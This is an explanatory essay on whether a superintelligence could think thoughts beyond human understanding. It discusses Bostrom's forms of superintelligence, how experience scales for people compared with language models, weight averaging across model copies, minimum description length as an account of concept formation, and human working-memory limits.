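# Superintelligence as an expanded mind: wider experience, richer concepts and the limits of human understanding

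## What makes a mind larger than a human one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Earlier, in 1965, I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Both definitions concern performance and leave open what such a mind would think about. A further claim is that a mind with more knowledge than any person, and more connections within that knowledge, might think thoughts that people cannot.

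The claim is harder to assess than it sounds in this loose form. A mind can have "more" than a human one in several ways, and people can be unable to think something in several ways. An argument that works for one combination may fail for another.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it improves when it gains members or becomes better organised. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* uses Albert Einstein to illustrate all three. It illustrates speed with a mind that invents general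 relativity within an hour, collective intelligence with a team of Einsteins, and quality with a comparison between Einstein and a person with an intellectual disability.

Speed and numbers are more like each other than either is like quality. Someone who thought and worked at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A group also has to divide its task and spend effort on communication. *Superintelligence 5* therefore suggests that a single fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can. Groups combine varied knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

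According to AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closer to collective superintelligence than to either of the other forms, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Adding more people may not close much of that gap. One participant in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way scientific results are organised and spread. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Nobody in the discussion had data that could distinguish between the two explanations.

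Quality is the form of superintelligence that bears on unfamiliar thoughts, but it has the weakest definition. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, describes a system that is no slower than an ordinary person's mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This definition is nearly circular, so most of the explanation comes from Bostrom's two analogies.

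One comparison is between people and other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would presumably not work out chemistry, and neither would a crowd of chimpanzees. Another comparison is between people who have some cognitive ability and people who lack it. People with congenital amusia, for example, can hear and reason normally but struggle to recognise a familiar tune without its words, and trying harder does not fix this. By the same reasoning, there may be faculties that every human lacks. A participant in the discussion mentioned a suggestion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" that would specialise in modelling how computer code behaves. Human programmers have techniques for proving code correct, but this takes so much work that they usually skip the proof and fix mistakes later.

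The comparison with animals is less secure than it looks. Bostrom supports it with the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands, which he takes as a sign that human achievement owes much to the design of the brain and not just to membership of a giant collective. But he concedes in a footnote that even an isolated band draws on knowledge that many earlier generations passed down through language. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that the most distinctive human accomplishments, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, require language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and that many animals have all of these except complex language. If so, the distance between people and apes may owe less to a better brain than to the accumulation of knowledge through language, and the analogy supports the idea of a mind with more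 experience as much as one with a new kind of thought. However, language is itself a major capability that apes lack and would not gain with extra time, which is the kind of difference Bostrom's analogy needs.

Another worry is that higher-quality thinking might only be faster thinking. Bostrom points out in a note that people can carry out, very slowly, the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can probably perform any computation. If so, a patient human could compute anything that a quality superintelligence computes. One reply, from the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, is that being able to carry out a procedure doesn't mean being able to find it. A monkey with an immensely fast computer would know that it wanted bananas but have no idea how to use the machine to get them. Another reply from the same discussion is that the two kinds of improvement have different effects.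 A steady gain in speed shortens every task steadily, while a gain in quality can suddenly make one hopeless task quick and leave others unchanged. This reply is weaker, since a much faster search through possible designs can look, from outside, exactly like a better designer.

Bostrom expects the distinction to matter less in the long run. The three forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each does well, but any of them could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

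### Concepts, representations and ontologies

A shopper who picks up an avocado and judges it ripe is using a concept. A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps its holder sort, predict or act in new cases. The concept "ripe" helps the shopper tell this avocado from unripe ones, predict that it will be brown by the weekend and decide whether to buy it for tonight. The shopper can also apply it to a variety of mango they have never handled.

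A representation is the internal pattern of activity by which a brain or an artificial network stands for something. In the shopper's brain it is a pattern of firing neurons, while in a fruit-sorting machine's network it is usually a list of numbers, and the list for a ripe avocado differs in some regular way from the list for a hard one. A representation is distinct from a concept, since two minds can share a concept and represent it quite differently. A network can also represent a regularity that no language has a word for.

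An ontology is the set of kinds of things and relations that a mind uses to describe the world. A shopper's ontology includes fruit, colours, softness and days of the week. A plant chemist's also includes ethylene, a gas that ripening fruit gives off and that makes nearby fruit ripen faster. Both may know, as a kitchen trick, that an avocado softens sooner in a bag with a banana, but the chemist also understands this as one instance of a relation between a gas and living tissue, and can say where else to look for it.

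### Experience, connections and complexity

The phrase "a larger mind" covers three different kinds of growth. One is more experience, which here means everything a mind has learned from, including text, sensory data and the results of its own actions. A wholesaler who has handled a million avocados will judge ripeness better than a shopper, but may have the same concept of ripeness.

A mind can also be larger because it makes more connections among things it already knows. City dwellers in the nineteenth century noticed that trees near leaking gas mains lost their leaves early. Citrus growers later noticed that lemons turned yellow in rooms with kerosene stoves. Ethylene caused both effects, and someone who connects the two learns something they would not learn from more examples of either. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of facts. A mind that knows *n*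 things has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to consider, which is 45 pairs for ten things and 499,500 for a thousand. Nearly all of those pairs are worthless, so a mind with more connections needs a way to find the useful ones as well as a larger memory.

A larger mind could also have more complex concepts, which combine more parts and relations into a single unit. For example, a "plant hormone" is a substance that a plant makes itself, that acts as a signal in tiny doses, and that has one effect in a fruit and another in a leaf. Learners have to hold such parts in mind together before they become a single concept, and human working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at one moment, has room for only four or five items by Bostrom's figure. He thinks it is clear that machines could have much better working memory.

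*Superintelligence 5* is less sure, since a sheet of paper already extends working memory, and admits to not understanding well why working memory is so small to begin with. One participant suggested that the work grows too quickly as items are added. If the mind matches every item against every other, the work grows roughly as *n*²; if it tries the items in every possible order, the work grows as *n*! (the product of all whole numbers up to *n*). Going from five items to nine raises the work from 25 units to 81 in the first case and from 120 to 362,880 in the second. This is a guess about how working memory operates, but it gives a reason to doubt that a machine could expand working memory and keep everything else the same.

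None of these kinds of growth guarantees the others. An archive holds more records than anyone could read but forms no concepts, and a mathematician may build intricate concepts from narrow experience.

### Four senses of "beyond us"

When someone says that a thought lies beyond human beings, the obstacle may be mild or absolute.

| Sense | What people lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown so far | The answer; they already have every concept that the question needs | Whether anything lives in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa |
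| Not yet conceived | The concept, though a person could learn it | Plant hormones, for the citrus growers with their stoves |
| Unlearnable in practice | Enough time, memory or accuracy, though each single step is within their powers | The complete course of arithmetic by which a large neural network arrives at one answer |
| Unlearnable in principle | A mind of the right make-up, so that no amount of time, teaching or note-taking would help | A mortgage, for a dog |

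The last row uses a dog as its example because any human example would be open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that human minds also have this kind of "cognitive closure" towards certain truths, while defenders of the "universality thesis" hold that humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can.

A machine-only concept is one that a machine uses and no human yet has. It could belong in any of the lower three rows. Some of the chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, may belong in "not yet conceived", because people might be able to learn them even though nobody had taught them.

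The Turing machine argument is relevant to the distinction between what humans can do in practice and what they can do in principle, but it establishes less about that distinction than it seems to. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* reckoned that writing out the contents of one ordinary computer's memory by hand, just once, would probably take longer than a human life. Human error is another obstacle, though a well-designed procedure could tolerate a fair number of mistakes. Even a clerk who finished and executed every step correctly might have no idea what the calculation was about, and so would have carried out the computation behind a thought without having the thought.

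### Whether minds fall on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the ranking that the word "larger" suggests, with animals low on the scale, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. A system can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others. To reduce its performance to one number, someone has to list the types of task, score the system on each and decide how much each type counts. They argue that no choice of list and weights is the right one, so for every choice that gives one result, an equally plausible choice gives a very different one.

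Which of two minds ranks higher can depend on how the tasks are weighted, even when their abilities stay the same. Suppose one mind scores 9 and 2 on two tasks and another scores 5 on both. With equal weights, the first leads by 5.5 to 5. If the second task counts for 70 per cent, the first trails by 4.1 to 5.

A single number could still be informative if abilities rose and fell together. Perhaps they do to some degree in humans, so IQ tests may measure more than skill at puzzles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this correlation holds for other kinds of mind. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, they argue, but this does not establish that the models can respond flexibly to the wide range of situations that people handle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with errors that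 few people would make. For example, an image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the picture that no person can see. They cite 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features in such images that people cannot see, which suggests that the mistake comes from sensitivity to something real.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online essay from 2018, argues that Bostrom shifts between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. According to the essay, his case for runaway self-improvement needs the first meaning to explain why a superintelligence would be good at designing AI, and the second to explain why its intelligence would grow exponentially. A commenter replied that a machine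 could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning. That is possible and would rescue much of Bostrom's argument, but it is a conjecture, and neither side offered evidence that settles it.

Even if the critics are right, two comparisons between minds still work, because neither requires deciding how much each ability counts. First, one mind can be larger than another in a stated respect, such as having learned from more text, linking more fields, or using concepts with more parts. Second, one mind can match another at every task and beat it at some, which puts it ahead however the tasks are weighted. Bostrom's definition is close to this second comparison, since it requires superiority in virtually all domains rather than a high total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not claim that such a mind is impossible, but they think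 a mind with uneven abilities is much more likely. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ.

The claim that a machine could have thoughts unfamiliar to people doesn't require it to be better than people at everything. A machine might hold a concept that no person has and still fail at something a child finds easy, so its mistakes are poor evidence that it has nothing new to teach. Its successes also wouldn't show that it had every concept people have.

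## Learning from more experience than a lifetime holds

More experience is the easiest of the three kinds of growth to measure, at least when it consists of words. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates how many words of English a person encounters. It starts from recordings of students who wore microphones and spoke about 16,000 words a day. If they heard as many words as they spoke, conversation gave them about 11.7 million words a year, or just over 700 million by the age of 60. The paper also considers someone who reads 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth. That person would encounter 6.3 billion words by 60, which is a practical upper limit.

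How much language people encounter depends heavily on their households and habits. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a 20-year-old has heard or read between 30 million words, if they heard little speech and did not read, and 400 million, if they read two or three books a week.

Large language models are networks that learn by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 500 billion tokens by Frank's figures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion. Alibaba used about 36 trillion, in 119 languages, for its Qwen3 models, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). At 1.3 tokens to the word, the rate that *Reading Without a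 Reader* (2026) assumes, the larger DeepSeek model took in about 25 trillion words.

| Person | Words met | How many times more the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took in |
|---|---|---|
| Keen reader aged 20 (Frank's upper estimate) | 400 million | about 63,000 |
| 60-year-old, from conversation alone | 700 million | about 36,000 |
| 60-year-old who has always had the television on | 1.6 billion | about 15,000 |
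| 60-year-old who has read for 16 hours a day since birth | 6.3 billion | about 4,000 |

The amount of new material grows more slowly than these ratios suggest, because common words keep recurring and rare ones turn up only in very large amounts of text. In the formula that Brysbaert and colleagues use, the number of different words in a text grows roughly as the 0.56th power of its length. The non-stop reader meets nine times as many words as the person who only talks, but only three and a half times as many different ones (543,000 against 157,000, including names and misspellings).

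Models need much less text to learn common patterns. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on a human-sized amount of text could produce only incoherent autocompletion. In the BabyLM competition, described in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), researchers have since trained models on 100 million words or fewer. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) concludes from the results that such models can learn robust generalisations about language. The content of the data can also matter more than the amount. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a small model trained on 100 million tokens, with a tiny targeted change to the data, scored 78.9 per cent on one test of grammar. A model with over 500 times as many parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6 per cent, about the same as guessing.

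### A difference too small for one doctor to notice

If learning ordinary grammar takes no more text than a person encounters, the advantage of more experience must lie elsewhere. It may help reveal patterns too faint to detect in one lifetime.

Suppose that one surgical technique causes a complication in 1.0 per cent of patients and another in 1.1 per cent. A doctor wants to tell them apart with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching the real difference. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

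*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two complication rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen levels of risk. With rates of 0.010 and 0.011, *n* is about 163,000, so the two groups together need 326,000 patients. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years sees 200,000 in all.

Even that total is generous, because it assumes that every patient has one of the two operations. If only one in a hundred does, the doctor sees 1,000 patients per technique in a whole career, and should expect ten complications with one and eleven with the other. However attentive or talented, the doctor could not tell from those results which technique is safer. The combined records of 163 such careers would be enough to tell.

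Medicine already combines records this way, through trials and registries, so humanity as a whole can detect the difference in risk. But individual doctors learn of each finding by reading about it in a journal, and they can read and remember only so many. A machine that learned from the records themselves could pick up thousands of equally faint differences and use them together. It could also pick up false ones, and more data wouldn't necessarily correct them. If surgeons tend to use the second technique on frailer patients, a larger archive will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

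### Copies that pool what they learn

People pool experience by telling each other about it, which loses most of the detail. A brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of that brain, so a pupil has to rebuild the teacher's knowledge by imitating what the teacher says and does. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". He thinks digital machines have a much better way to pool experience.

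An artificial network keeps its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Engineers can run identical copies of a network on many computers and give each copy different data. Each copy calculates how to change each weight to fit its own data better. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so they remain identical. For example, if one copy calculates an increase of 0.4 for a certain weight and another calculates a decrease of 0.2, both raise it by 0.1. After many rounds, every copy has weights that reflect all the data, although it has processed only its own share. This is Hinton's explanation of how chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

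In CEOInterviews' interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average their weights. By comparison, all the conversation in a person's first 60 years comes to 14 billion bits, even at a generous 20 bits a word. Much of the trillion is presumably redundant, so the gap in knowledge is smaller than the gap in bits.

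Averaging works only if the copies are nearly the same, because a given weight must have the same function in each. Networks that have trained apart for long may have become too different to average. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined them by distillation. In this method, a single student model generates its own answers and is trained to match more closely the probabilities that the specialists assign to each next token. This is closer to teaching than to Hinton's averaging, but the student receives the teacher's probability for every possible next token, whereas a human pupil hears only the word the teacher chose.

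The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes Tapestry, a plan by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Each country, university or company would train a model on its own data and send only the weights to a central server, which would average them. Hospitals could then learn from one another's patients without sharing the records. LeCun has yet to show that averaging works for models trained on such different data.

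In a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) notes that copying has another benefit, because each new copy can start with everything its predecessors learned. Copies that merge their weights also avoid much of the communication that slows human groups, so they are more like one learner living many lives at once than like a team.

### Senses for code and for molecules

A new kind of input might do more to change what a mind can think about than a larger amount of a familiar kind.

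In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divides a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A sensory modality such as vision includes both the eye and the parts of the brain that turn raw signals into edges, surfaces and objects. Yudkowsky thinks human concepts and thoughts depend on these systems, which evolved for other purposes, and that the first AI researchers were wrong to assume intelligence could do without them.

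He proposed that a machine could have a sense for computer code, the "codic cortex" mentioned earlier. Someone who glances at a table sees that a cup is about to fall off it, without working out where the cup is. But a programmer who looks at an unfamiliar program sees letters and symbols, and usually has to reason step by step about what the program will do. A machine with a sense for code might notice an endless loop as directly as a person notices the cup.

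People can go some way towards a sense for code with the senses they already have. Experienced programmers spot certain errors at a glance, and Yudkowsky mentions evidence that the brain areas for recognising faces also support other kinds of fine visual expertise. It is unclear whether a machine needs a specially designed sense. Current language models take in code as tokens, just as they do ordinary prose, and many write working programs. Training on enough code may produce the equivalent of a sense for it without anyone planning one.

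Biological sequences are further from anything people perceive. A genome is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a chain made from twenty kinds of amino acid. A network can learn from such strings without any human description of what they do, by predicting the next letter or filling in letters its developers have hidden. Evolution tends to eliminate changes that break a protein, so the surviving sequences carry traces of what works, and a network has to pick up some of those traces to predict the sequences well. People can print out the same letters but can't absorb them. The non-stop reader, taking one letter in the time of one word, would need nearly 30 years to read the three billion letters of a single human genome.

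In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum doubts how much such systems understand. He finds it odd that programs beat human biologists at protein folding yet don't know what a protein, a cell or a body is. If a concept is anything that helps predict new cases, then a folding program has concepts of some kind, since it predicts the shapes of new proteins. But those concepts are isolated. A biologist who knows that a protein sits in the wall of a cell can ask what passes through it, while a folding program has nothing to connect the shape to. A new sense would enlarge a mind much more if that mind also knew the rest of biology.

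### Data that a machine makes for itself

Everything so far relies on data that people or nature have already produced. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think the limits of this supply are the main obstacle to superhuman ability. Both work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that those data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. A machine that learns from its own actions gets better data as it improves, because a more capable machine tries more informative things.

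Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks each step.

Silver and Sutton expect later machines to differ from chatbots in four ways. They would learn continuously over months or years, whereas a chatbot usually starts afresh with each conversation. They would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through dialogue. They might plan and reason in forms unlike human language. Their rewards would come from the results of their actions. At present an expert often judges an answer before anyone has tried it, and a machine that learns from such judgments cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton compare an expert's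 advance approval of a recipe with the response of someone who has eaten the cake and enjoyed it. The eater's response is better information, even though it still comes from a person.

AlphaProof is a favourable case because a proof checker can quickly establish with certainty whether a proof is correct. The rules of chess and Go determine the result of a game just as quickly and certainly, and AlphaZero found strategies in both that human players later took up. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing programs never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They propose a reward that combines measurements according to what a user asks for. If a user asked to get fitter, the system might compute a score from heart rate, sleep and steps, then correct it using the user's satisfaction. This is a sketch, and they give no experiment showing that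 it works across the range of things people want.

The time that real-world events take also limits how fast a machine can learn. Silver and Sutton note that trials of a new drug can't be finished overnight, and they think this might slow AI's self-improvement. To compare the two surgical techniques, a machine that controlled many operating theatres could reach 326,000 patients sooner than any doctor, but if the complication appears ten years after the operation, the machine would still have to wait that long to count it.

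An agent limited to human data can still go beyond existing human knowledge, because no one person has read everything that people have written, and two published facts may have a consequence that nobody has drawn. Silver and Sutton go too far when they say otherwise. Human text limits such an agent to what someone could work out from all of it together.

### Where more experience stops helping

Large token totals can count the same material more than once. The 23.5 trillion tokens used to train the model in *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) are "nominal" tokens. They include two samples of ten trillion tokens each from one source corpus, and a curated corpus of one trillion that the developers used twice. A model can learn things on a second pass that it missed on the first, but it gets no new cases, just as a doctor who rereads the files of 2,000 surgical patients gets no new patients.

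Text also contains human concepts, because writers record what they notice in the categories they already have. A citrus grower's diary might mention the stove and the yellow lemons, but it couldn't mention ethylene if the grower had never heard of it. A machine that read many such diaries might infer a hidden cause, but only from details the growers thought worth writing down. Text passes on writers' mistakes as well. Silver and Sutton suggest that a machine that had learned to reason from human thoughts and answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. In their view, people needed experiments to move past each historical way of thinking, and a machine without any contact with the world would only repeat what people already believed.

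People also learn a great deal without words. *To model human linguistic prediction* points out that most people know bananas are yellow from seeing them, while a model that has only text must learn this from a sentence. LeCun estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much through vision alone. That is about 1.6 million bytes a second over four years of twelve-hour days. LeCun concedes that most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, so the comparison has the same weakness as a count of repeated tokens. But it does show that comparing only words leaves out most of a child's experience.

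Cameras could close part of this gap. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun wants systems that learn from images, video, audio and scientific data and that predict how an action will change the world. Other parts are harder to supply. According to Frank, children also learn from touch, taste, smell, the body's sense of itself and conversations they take part in. A machine may have read millions of descriptions of hunger without ever needing food. Its experience could be far larger than a person's in most respects and still leave out things that every person knows.

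Some questions would stay hard even for a mind that had every sense and unlimited records. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every two days. Ten doublings take 20 days and multiply an error by about a thousand, so measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days. A millionfold improvement would extend it by about 40.

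Getting the extra precision by averaging independent readings also takes a lot of data. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, so making it a thousand times smaller takes a million times as many.

Chaos limits forecasts of particular events much more than knowledge of general patterns. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year, but July will probably be warmer than January. LeCun gives the similar example of a dropped bottle, which people know will fall and perhaps splash, though they cannot predict where each drop will land.

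## How new concepts form and how complex they can be

A mind still has to form concepts from the cases it has on record, however many there are. One well-developed theory treats this as a kind of compression. If data contain a regularity, someone who knows it can describe the data with fewer symbols, and the reduction in length measures how much that person has learned. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced this idea in 1978 as the minimum description length principle. In the version given in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the best explanation of a set of data is the one that describes them most briefly.

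Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the principle with three strings of 10,000 binary digits, or bits. The first repeats "0001" 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. Someone who knows this proportion can encode the third string in roughly 7,200 bits, using about 0.32 bits for each 0 and 2.32 for each 1.

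Under the principle, the best hypothesis *H* for the data *D* is the one that gives the smallest value of

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*)

*L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis. It equals −log₂ *P*(*D*|*H*), where *P*(*D*|*H*) is the probability of the data under the hypothesis, so more probable data take fewer bits.

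Reducing one of the two terms often increases the other. Suppose someone wants to fit a curve to 20 scattered points. A straight line takes only two numbers to state, but it misses most of the points, and the description has to include every miss. A polynomial of the 19th degree can pass through all 20 points, but it takes 20 numbers, so it saves nothing. It also tends to predict new points badly because it fits the random errors in the old ones. The shortest total description usually comes from a curve between these two, such as a cubic, which takes four numbers and leaves small errors.

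A concept is like an addition to *H*. It makes *H* longer once, then slightly shortens the description of the data each time it applies. For example, a single entry for ethylene accounts for both the yellow lemons and the leafless trees.

### When a rare regularity is worth a concept

Suppose a concept takes 1,000 bits to store, about as much as a 50-word definition at 20 bits a word. If it makes what comes next 32 times more probable each time it applies, it saves 5 bits per use. After 200 uses, it has saved as many bits as it takes to store.

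Now suppose the concept can be used once in every 10 million words. A person who encounters 770 million words, or about 66 years of conversation at the rate given earlier, could use it 77 times. That would save 385 bits, but describing the concept takes 1,000, so the shorter description leaves it out and records the 77 cases as coincidences. A learner that encounters 15 trillion words could use the concept 1.5 million times and save 7.5 million bits.

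In general, a concept pays for itself when

*N* × *f* × *s* > *c*

where *N* is the number of words the learner meets, *f* is the number of occasions per word, *s* is the saving on each occasion and *c* is the cost of storage. With the same cost and saving, the person can afford a concept that applies at least once in about 3.9 million words. The larger learner can afford one that applies once in 75 billion. Rare regularities therefore earn a concept only in a large experience base.

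The figures are invented, and the number of bits needed to store the concept is the least certain of them. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which makes *L*(*H*) partly arbitrary. This is a problem for statisticians, but it fits how people learn. Someone who already has the concepts "gas", "ripening" and "hormone" can store the concept of ethylene in a few words, while someone without them has to store those as well. If existing knowledge cut the storage needed from 1,000 bits to 300, 60 uses would save as many bits as storing the concept takes, so the person's 77 occasions would be enough. The same experience can therefore make more new concepts worth storing for a mind with more connected knowledge.

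People also get most of their concepts from each other. A student can learn about ethylene from a teacher in a minute, without seeing 200 cases. Humanity as a whole has far more experience than any machine. At the same rate of conversation, eight billion people hear about 9 × 10¹⁶ words a year, roughly 6,000 times the larger learner's total. But, as with the two surgical techniques, someone has to pool the cases before anyone can detect the regularity.

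Consequences also affect which concepts a mind forms, but description length doesn't account for them, so it gives no extra credit to a concept that applies once in a lifetime and saves the person's life. Description length can only rank hypotheses, not generate them, so a machine might have enough experience to justify a concept and never come up with it. Grünwald notes that no program can find the shortest description of every possible set of data.

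### How models and people sort everyday things

Language models learn partly in the way this theory describes. Training a network to predict the next token reduces −log *P* for the text, which is the *L*(*D*|*H*) term. The usual training objective doesn't count the length of the hypothesis, but a network has a fixed number of weights, so it can't store everything.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the categories formed by more than 40 language models with those formed by people. The human data came from 1970s experiments in which people rated how well each of 1,049 items fitted a category such as "furniture" or "bird". To find the models' categories, the researchers grouped items with similar representations using k-means, a standard clustering method.

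The groups resembled the human categories. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at their best-performing layer. A model's size mattered less than its design. BERT-large, an older model that learned by filling in missing words, scored 0.60 with 340 million parameters, and some models a hundred times larger did no better.

Agreement was much weaker within categories. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. If a network represented birds in the same way, its numbers for "robin" should be closer to those for "bird" than its numbers for "penguin" are. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, and it was even weaker at the layers that separated the categories best.

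Shani and colleagues also scored how well each set of categories balances brevity against detail. Their formula resembles description length:

score = *I*(*X*;*C*) + *β* × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

*I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they are all in one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 3 bits if each has its own group. Putting everything in one group therefore makes this term as small as possible, but it increases the distances because unlike items are grouped together. *β* determines how much the distances count, and the researchers set it to 1.

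Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

The scoring method favours the models, however. It measures distances between a network's own lists of numbers, and k-means groups items to make those distances small. The people who rated birds and furniture in the 1970s were not trying to do that, so their categories could hardly have scored better. The weak match with human judgments of typicality is better evidence of a real difference between models and people.

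One likely reason for that difference is that people and models predict different things. A person may use the concept "bird" to choose food for a pet, decide what to cook or work out what just moved in a hedge, while a network that learns only from text uses it to predict words. Two minds could compress equally well and still form different categories, because each keeps the details that matter for its own *D*.

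The study also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of its training. Most of its agreement with human categories appeared in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. This is what we would expect from the description-length account, since common categories are the first to save more description than they take to define. But the study didn't follow rare categories, and all its categories came from people, so it could not have detected a concept that only machines have. It also couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the method needs access to a network's internal numbers. The largest model it tested had 72 billion parameters.

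### How many things a person can relate at once

A regularity can be common enough to justify a concept but too complex for a learner to notice. To see what several cases have in common, a learner may need to hold them in mind at once. The evidence on how much this depends on working memory is mixed. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* reports an earlier finding by McDaniel and colleagues that people who learned the rule behind a set of examples had better working memory than people who memorised the examples. However, the paper's own title describes these learning strategies as independent of working memory.

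In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven chunks in mind at once, where a chunk is a unit such as a digit, a word or a familiar phrase. Later estimates are lower, such as the three to five meaningful items that Cowan (2010) gives for young adults in *The Magical Mystery Four*. The limit is hard to measure partly because people group items together without being asked. According to *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, experimenters can measure it only under conditions that reveal what the chunks are, such as by preventing people from combining items into larger ones. Researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the attention that keeps chunks in mind, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains.

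The limit on working memory may apply less to the items than to the links between them. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were usually other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. They knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went.

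Links are also central to the theory of Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, measure the difficulty of a mental step by how many things a person has to relate at once. If someone chooses a restaurant only by how much money they have, the choice involves two things, the money and the restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, it involves three. If hunger changes the effect of both, it involves four, and Halford and colleagues think people can rarely relate more than four things in a single step.

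A task can have many steps and still be easy by this measure, because only the most complex step counts. Counting a box of peas takes a long time but never requires much thought. One of their examples is short but surprisingly hard: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. Most of the effort goes into finding a place to start, because each part of the "if" clause makes sense only in relation to the others.

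Each extra term makes a relation much harder to represent. Suppose each term can take ten values. Two separate two-term relations have 100 possible combinations each, or 200 in all, while a single four-term relation has 10,000. The four-term relation also links six pairs of terms, while the two-term relations link only two in total.

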